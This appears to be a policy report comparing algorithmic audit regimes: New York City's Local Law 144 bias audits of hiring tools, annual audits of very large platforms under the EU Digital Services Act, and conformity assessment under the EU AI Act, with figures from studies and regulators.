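The definition bars these ties but does not require a licence, an examination or minimum experience, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors. The rules also leave much to the auditor's judgement. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

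### The impact ratio

The one thing the rules spell out is the arithmetic. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates

selection rate = people in a group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for a job, and 200 of the men and 90 of the women move forward. The selection rate is 200/500 = 40% for men and 90/300 = 30% for women. Men are the most selected group, so their impact ratio is 1, and the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

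Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates

scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median ÷ people in the group.

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group. In both cases the auditor separately compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, such as Black women with white men.

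People usually judge an impact ratio against 0.8. This benchmark, the four-fifths rule, comes from employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). *Auditing the Audits* adds that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and not the legal test for discrimination.

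New York adopted the calculation without the benchmark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The same is true of a ratio of 0.33, the result for Asian women in one of DCWP's own examples, which involves a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". DCWP confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result, although laws against discrimination still apply. Discrimination complaints go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

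A fixed pass mark would also have problems, because the ratio is often imprecise. In the example with 800 applicants, the 95% confidence interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. The difference between men and women is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the employer cannot be sure that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. If six more women had moved forward, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

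The ratio means very little for small groups. In another of the department's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify the omission and still report the group's numbers. This avoids misleading ratios, but the smallest groups may never get a usable result.

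### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample. The required calculations measure who moves forward, not whether those people are better at the job. Like the flag rate in Amsterdam, the impact ratio does not account for mistakes, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

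The law also does not require figures for disability, age or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and co-authors that attributes this partly to industry lobbying. Nearly every audit Gerchick's team read covered only sex and race, so auditors evidently treat the legal minimum as sufficient.

The scoring rate has a further weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that comparing the share of each group that scores above the median cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, one of the firms that conduct these audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20,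 no woman gets an interview.

The audit may also use mostly other companies' data, because an auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. In this invented example, two employers use the same software but set different cut-off scores.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
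|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Combined | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 0.92 |

Employer B can lawfully publish the 0.92, and its applicants would have no way to discover the 0.50. There is a reasonable case for pooling, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But the rules also let large employers pool their data, even with employers hiring for different kinds of jobs, and don't require anyone to publish the separate figures.

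If there is too little historical data, an auditor can use test data instead. DCWP sets no requirements for how to produce it, except that the published summary must explain where it came from.

### What employers have published

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months, a figure from the study by Groves and co-authors.

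Wright and co-authors, a team that included researchers at Cornell University, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reports 18 out of 391. Gerchick and colleagues count 13 unique audit reports in the same study, presumably because some employers had posted the same one. The reports were hard to find because employers put them in different parts of their websites.

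Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and did not limit themselves to a fixed list of employers. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city kept no public collection of audits and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

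In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and co-authors that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain many ratios. The department's example of an audit for a selection tool has 23. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. How good an audit looks therefore depends on whether an employer quotes the share of its ratios above 0.8 or a critic quotes the lowest one.

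Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Many of the figures rest on incomplete data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors cannot fill the gap by guessing someone's race from their name, because the department forbids inferred data. To see how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possible results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s move forward, and x applicants are unknown, then

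s/(n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose the example with 500 men and 300 women had another 100 applicants whose sex was unknown. If all 100 were women whom the employer rejected, the women's rate would be 90/400 = 22.5%. If all were women who moved forward, it would be 190/400 = 47.5%. With the men's rate still at 40%, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19.

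Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more plausible, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

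The quality of the audits also varied. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. One audit used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, so its results did not reflect how the software treated applicants. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. The researchers attributed this to different views about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. Several employers' audits of HireVue tools appeared to contain the same results, perhaps because the auditor had pooled the data.

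One auditor told clients whether their tools had "passed", even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The search of 391 employers found no posted audit for 373 of them, but nobody can tell from their websites whether they broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software counts as an automated employment decision tool, and it does not have to publish that decision or send it to the city. An employer without a posted audit may have no such software, may use it only to find potential applicants, may give the score no more weight than an interview, or may be breaking the law. Wright and co-authors call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish a violation from a lawful decision not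 to publish.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. This could protect applicants from biased software, but nobody audits the human recruiters who take over.

Employers had a legitimate interest in a clear definition. In a comment on the draft rules published by the City of New York, Mike Fetzer warned that the wording could still cover many tools that people would not normally regard as AI. But the final test depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, and the employer can change or misdescribe that weight without outsiders noticing. A register in which employers listed their hiring software and explained each exemption would let the city check those claims.

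### What auditors say

Groves and co-authors interviewed auditors and others who worked under the law. The auditors said they had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and worried that the vague rules would let bad actors pick favourable data or follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, and auditors have a commercial interest in rules that require more auditing. But the auditors' account fits the published reports, in which test data and pooling make some results nearly impossible to interpret.

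Several audit firms have said publicly that the required calculations are not enough. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate the audit. The work convinced them that there are problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it includes. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for extras such as the governance criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, since a cheaper auditor can lawfully omit them.

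Employers can also fairly say that a low ratio does not prove discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 might result from a requirement that matters for the job, such as a professional licence that fewer women in the applicant pool hold. The auditor would have to study the job to find out, which the law does not require.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test complaints and repeated some of the department's own checks. They concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

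The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same numbers.

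The 17 possible violations are unconfirmed, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies were also unusual because Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as having published audits. The comparison is strong evidence that the department's reviews missed problems, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers use a covered tool and publish nothing, which is probably the more serious violation.

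The department did not use its formal investigation workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations, though it could have done both.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would help, but applicants who get no notice usually don't know that software scored them, so those with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to complain.

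The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

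### What the city has changed since

The city has made more changes to the department that enforces the law than to the law itself. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The department's priorities also include junk fees, subscriptions and personalised prices, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and hiring audits.

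The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's page on the law, addresses part of the Comptroller's criticism by listing three violations that people can report and linking to an online form. The page still directs employers to the original law and rule.

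The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's employees and its hiring. It does not change Local Law 144, which still sets no pass mark or test of auditors' skill and requires no explanation of why a tool is exempt.

The department could still learn much more under the existing law. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, and it now has its own analysts. It could ask a random sample of large employers which hiring software they use and how much weight they give the scores, then work out how many of the missing audits are violations.

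## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor has to judge whether a company has properly assessed the risks its service creates and done enough to reduce them. New York's auditors, by contrast, calculate ratios and don't have to read an impact assessment. The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them have published audit reports every year since late 2024, so the DSA is probably the largest working example of outside auditors checking impact assessments.

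### What the platforms must do

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" that its service and algorithms create, both every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces part of the law, lists the factors a platform must consider, starting with its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next.

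Article 35 requires the platform to reduce these risks, and Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit also covers simpler duties, such as publishing figures on content moderation.

Auditors cannot impose penalties. After a critical report, the platform has a month to set out what it will do, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

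### Who may audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced on Prighter, sets stricter conditions for auditors than New York does. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of objectivity.

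The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) added detailed rules for these audits. Several firms can share an audit and pool their skills, as long as each is independent. An accounting firm, for example, may bring in specialists in recommender systems.

The conditions still allow close relationships between auditors and platforms. A firm that audits a platform's accounts can also do the platform's DSA audit, and the conditions don't cap the share of a firm's income that may come from one client. The ten-year limit cannot force an auditor out before the 2030s, because the first audits covered a period that began in August 2023. Before hiring an auditor, the platform itself checks whether the firm is independent and skilled enough.

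### How the audit works

For every duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the accountants' two levels. It starts by estimating the audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. This has three parts: the risk that a breach occurs at all (inherent risk), that the platform's own checks miss an error (control risk), and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). The regulation prescribes no formula, but accounting textbooks multiply the three:

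audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose a video app has to recognise which of its users are children. The auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the app gets this badly wrong and a 50% chance that the company's own checks would miss the problem. To keep the audit risk at 5%, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5), or about 17%. The auditor therefore needs tests that would catch such a failure at least five times in six. The 60% and 50% figures are guesses, so the result is only a rough guide to how much testing to do.

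Platforms must give the auditor access to data, staff, algorithms and test environments. The preamble to the regulation recommends testing algorithms in simulated environments, scraping data from the live service and attacking the system to see whether it fails. But the binding text requires tests of the algorithms themselves only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary. Otherwise, the auditor can rely on analysing information and testing the platform's internal controls.

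The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The weakest part of the design is that the auditor bases the audit criteria on the benchmarks the platform says it uses to monitor its own compliance. According to the preamble, if a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Under such a rule, the invented benefits office could have set its pass mark at 60%, caught 62% of the planted errors and received a "positive with comments" conclusion, even if the auditor thought 60% was too low.

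The regulation gives auditors more guidance on the risk duties. They must decide whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They must also compare how the platform dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a safeguard, and judge whether the safeguard is effective. An auditor who followed these instructions closely could fail a platform that had met all its own benchmarks.

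### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published first-round audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of them. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's auditor was Holistic AI, which also audits hiring software in New York.

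In the first round, only Wikipedia received no negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026). In the second, 19 of the 23 services in scope received negative opinions. These totals are high mostly because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) counted the individual conclusions and found that the negative share fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments.

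KPMG, which is one of the auditors, describes this as a steady improvement. Its three percentages add up to 100 in each round, so they evidently leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, as happened at X, the negative share falls although the platform has not improved.

In the second round, content moderation drew the most negative conclusions, according to KPMG. Auditors also continued to find problems with terms and conditions, tools for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports. These duties are relatively concrete. An auditor can check whether a platform published a report on time and whether its figures are right, but judging whether a platform has done enough to protect elections is much harder.

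The third round was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Those guidelines give auditors something to judge platforms against besides the platforms' own benchmarks. Pornhub refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

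### Duties that auditors would not judge

Most first-round conclusions on the central duties of assessing and reducing systemic risks were positive or positive with comments. Albert found that auditors largely checked procedures, such as whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

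The auditors gave no conclusion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the accounting firms EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. It reasoned that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen.

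Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Daniel Holznagel, a critic of the practice, doubts its legal basis. An auditor can always base its conclusion on the evidence it has and state the limits, and FTI did judge X while an investigation was under way. The coalition's reason would be stronger if auditors had asked the Commission for the missing evidence and been refused. The practice removes the outside check on the duties that most worry the Commission.

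### KPMG's first audit of TikTok

KPMG's first report on TikTok shows how an accounting firm audits a recommender system. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares it with EY's reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. All four audits followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which auditors inspect records, watch staff work, ask questions, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves.

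The DSA requires platforms that offer different ways of ranking content to let users choose between them, and very large platforms must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. KPMG could not establish whether choosing an option changed TikTok's recommendations appropriately throughout the audited period, because it lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during that time.

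EY asked easier questions. On YouTube, its staff compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but didn't report how large it was. On Facebook and Instagram, they checked that users could find the option and change it at any time. Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted such limits, while the other platforms got positive ones despite comparable difficulties. The verdicts alone therefore don't show that TikTok's controls were worse, because KPMG may have set a higher standard of proof.

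KPMG also tested TikTok's compliance with the DSA's ban on ads that target people by profiling them on sensitive data, such as their health or sexual orientation. It checked that TikTok's moderation system automatically blocked ads that used forbidden keywords. Such a block would stop an advertiser who entered "depression", but KPMG's check would not show whether the advertiser could reach much the same people by targeting those who watch videos about insomnia late at night.

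KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because of the Commission's investigation, so it did not examine how the platform works out users' ages.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. To test the option without profiling, an auditor could set up 100 pairs of automated accounts. In each pair, one account would watch football videos to the end and the other would watch cookery videos. The auditor would then switch profiling off for both and record the next 200 videos each received. The auditor would do the same with pairs of accounts that had identical histories, since feeds differ somewhat by chance. If the feeds of the football and cookery accounts differed more than those of the accounts with identical histories, viewing history would still be affecting what the accounts were shown. Repeating the test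 every month would also address KPMG's problem with changes during the year.

Such tests can find faults that a review of documents would miss. Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would not have noticed that they were false. But automated accounts do not behave quite like people, and small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. An auditor would need to justify those choices as carefully as the sample size.

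### When the law gives no definition

The DSA bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are minors, but it does not define reasonable certainty. For Facebook and Instagram, EY interpreted the term by reference to the age the user had stated, so a 12-year-old who enters an adult's year of birth counts as an adult in the audit. For YouTube, EY reported that the company sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but EY gave no error rate and did not explain how it had checked.

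Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had stopped showing any ads to users it identified as minors. This is a stronger safeguard than the law requires, but it protects only children who told the truth about their age. An auditor could have measured how many minors Meta missed by estimating the ages of a random sample of users by another method, though this would raise privacy problems.

*DSA Audits*, by DSA Observatory, shows the same pattern for the duty to let users label paid promotion. It compares eight platforms popular with influencers. Auditors found all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some checked much more thoroughly than others.

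### Auditors' conclusions and the Commission's findings

If auditors and the Commission judged the same duties, outsiders could see how often they agreed. So far, they have rarely done so.

| Service | Subject | Auditor's first-round conclusion | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Negative (FTI) | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | None (EY) | Preliminary finding of a breach over scam ads, December 2026 |
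| TikTok | Protecting minors | None (KPMG) | Accusation of inadequate safety standards, July 2026 |
| AliExpress | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | None (KPMG) | €550 million fine related to illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |

FTI's report on X was the only one in the first round with negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this purely as a safeguard, without considering that the posts it left up might do harm.

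X refused to implement these recommendations, arguing that the scope of the duties was uncertain, that the Commission was still investigating, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the eventual decision. It then hired BDO. X (2025) published BDO's report, which covers August 2024 to June 2025 and, according to Albert, gives no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating. X thus replaced a firm that had criticised it with one whose industry group advised against judging those duties, and nothing in the DSA prevents this. Companies can also have good reasons to change auditors, and regular rotation is a safeguard in other fields.

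In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had breached the DSA. The fine was for breaches of transparency duties, so it neither confirms nor contradicts FTI's conclusions on systemic risk. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to have the fine overturned, with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

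In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood or severity of the risk from scam ads. Millions of these ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, some with fake or altered images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. The risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. An auditor who compared the risk before and after each safeguard, as the regulation requires, should have noticed this. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

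The Commission also objected to other parts of Meta's and TikTok's services in July 2026. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission found Meta's two apps addictive because of features such as infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations. According to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission cited risks to children on TikTok, including cyberbullying and predatory behaviour. Two years earlier, KPMG had declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors. This does not mean that KPMG missed the problem, but parents reading its report in 2024 would have learned nothing about whether the app was safe.

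### Accounting firms as auditors of algorithms

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) predicted much of this before the first reports came out. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, they examined the audit rules and the firms likely to sell the audits, including the firms' advertising and statements to lawmakers. They call auditing a question of political economy because the meaning of an "algorithmic audit" depends partly on who has the money, staff and legal recognition to carry one out. They warned that traditional auditors would standardise the work to suit their own methods. University researchers and small technical firms had spent years developing ways to test algorithms, and their ideas could be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines.

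The first round supports this prediction, since three accounting firms did nearly all the audits and used a general assurance standard, ISAE 3000. Many of the firms also had existing relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. But large accounting firms have practical advantages. The auditor has to cover dozens of duties in a year, which few small firms could do alone. ISAE 3000 also works well for some of the work, such as checking published figures.

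Auditors can fairly reply that the law sets almost no benchmarks for systemic risk and that the Commission has not told them how to treat duties under investigation. Solarova and colleagues, who want stricter tests, accept that rigid standards might not suit some platforms and could become outdated as algorithms change. Neither point explains why EY did not require an error rate for YouTube's age checks.

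A platform can replace a critical auditor the next year, as X's treatment of FTI shows, so hiring different kinds of firms would not be enough. Remedies that change who chooses the auditor are more promising. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and state-funded auditors. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, and a similar charge could fund auditors that the Commission selects. Platforms would probably challenge some of the Commission's choices in court, as several have challenged their designation as "very large".

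Outsiders also judge these audits from incomplete reports. Platforms may remove confidential information before publication, and Solarova and colleagues could not see the annexes that describe technical procedures in detail. Some tests may therefore have been better than the published reports suggest. The Commission receives the confidential versions, so redaction is a smaller problem for it than for the public. A platform could still publish sample sizes and error rates without revealing how its algorithm works.

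### ChatGPT

These duties now partly cover AI chatbots. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the DSA's duties extend to the many conversations that involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor might examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sites but not how it responds to a teenager who talks to it about self-harm.

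Chatbots inside designated platforms raise a similar problem. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly described the images as coming from outside X. An auditor who accepted that description would overlook the risk that Grok itself generates them.

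The public may not see the first audit report on ChatGPT until spring 2028. The audited period starts four months after the designation, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. Publication follows three months after that, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models that the auditor tested.

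## Certification bodies under the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. For most such systems, the company that built the system does the assessment itself. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires yearly outside audits of services that people already use.

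Those requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the work falls to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. In the invented benefits office example, the software company would be the provider and the city the deployer.

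The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard on how an organisation manages AI, but that certificate does not show that a particular system meets the Act's requirements.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. Or it may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

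The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two routes for the eight areas. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system. The other route involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the rules for products.

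| System | Route | Does an outside body check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body | Yes |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Internal control | No |
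| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually |
| Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Sector rules that are to take up the AI requirements | Depends on the sector |

If a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

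The third row includes the hypothetical benefits software and most hiring tools. The EU requires far more of a hiring tool than New York does, but it lets the maker judge whether the tool complies instead of requiring an outside auditor. The Commission can later move any of the seven areas to the notified-body route, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

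A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk despite appearing in Annex III, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. The system then needs no conformity assessment, but the provider has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. This is an improvement on New York, where an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no record. But the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but the public will see only which exemption the provider claims.

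### Internal control

Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

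For the benefits software, the documentation might state that a caseworker can overrule any recommendation, and the company's engineers could confirm that the button works. Annex VI does not require them to plant 200 wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers catch. When the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark itself, so the mark is not proof of an outside check.

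Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German Accreditation Body but write in their own names, describe another weakness of internal control in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The provider checks its quality management once, and nobody checks later whether it still follows its procedures. It has to repeat the assessment only if it substantially modifies the system.

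The practical argument for internal control is that outside assessors are scarce, and sending every exam-marking tool and CV filter to a notified body would create a long queue. National authorities can still investigate a system once it is on the market, but by then people have started to depend on it. Such investigations also require an authority that actively looks for problems, which New York's did not do.

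### What a notified body examines

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces at a stadium gate with photographs of banned supporters. If no harmonised standard covers the requirements, the company needs a notified body. It chooses one, sends in its documents and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The declaration stops it from applying to two bodies at once and using the more favourable result.

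The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes an assessment that begins with the quality management system. In this case, the notified body might ask who decides that a new version is ready for release and what the company does when the software identifies the wrong person.

The notified body then examines the technical documentation for the face-matching software itself. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used to train, validate and test the system. For example, if the company reports that the software recognises 98% of banned supporters, but nearly all the test photographs come from afternoon matches, the notified body can demand a test under floodlights. If the company's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.

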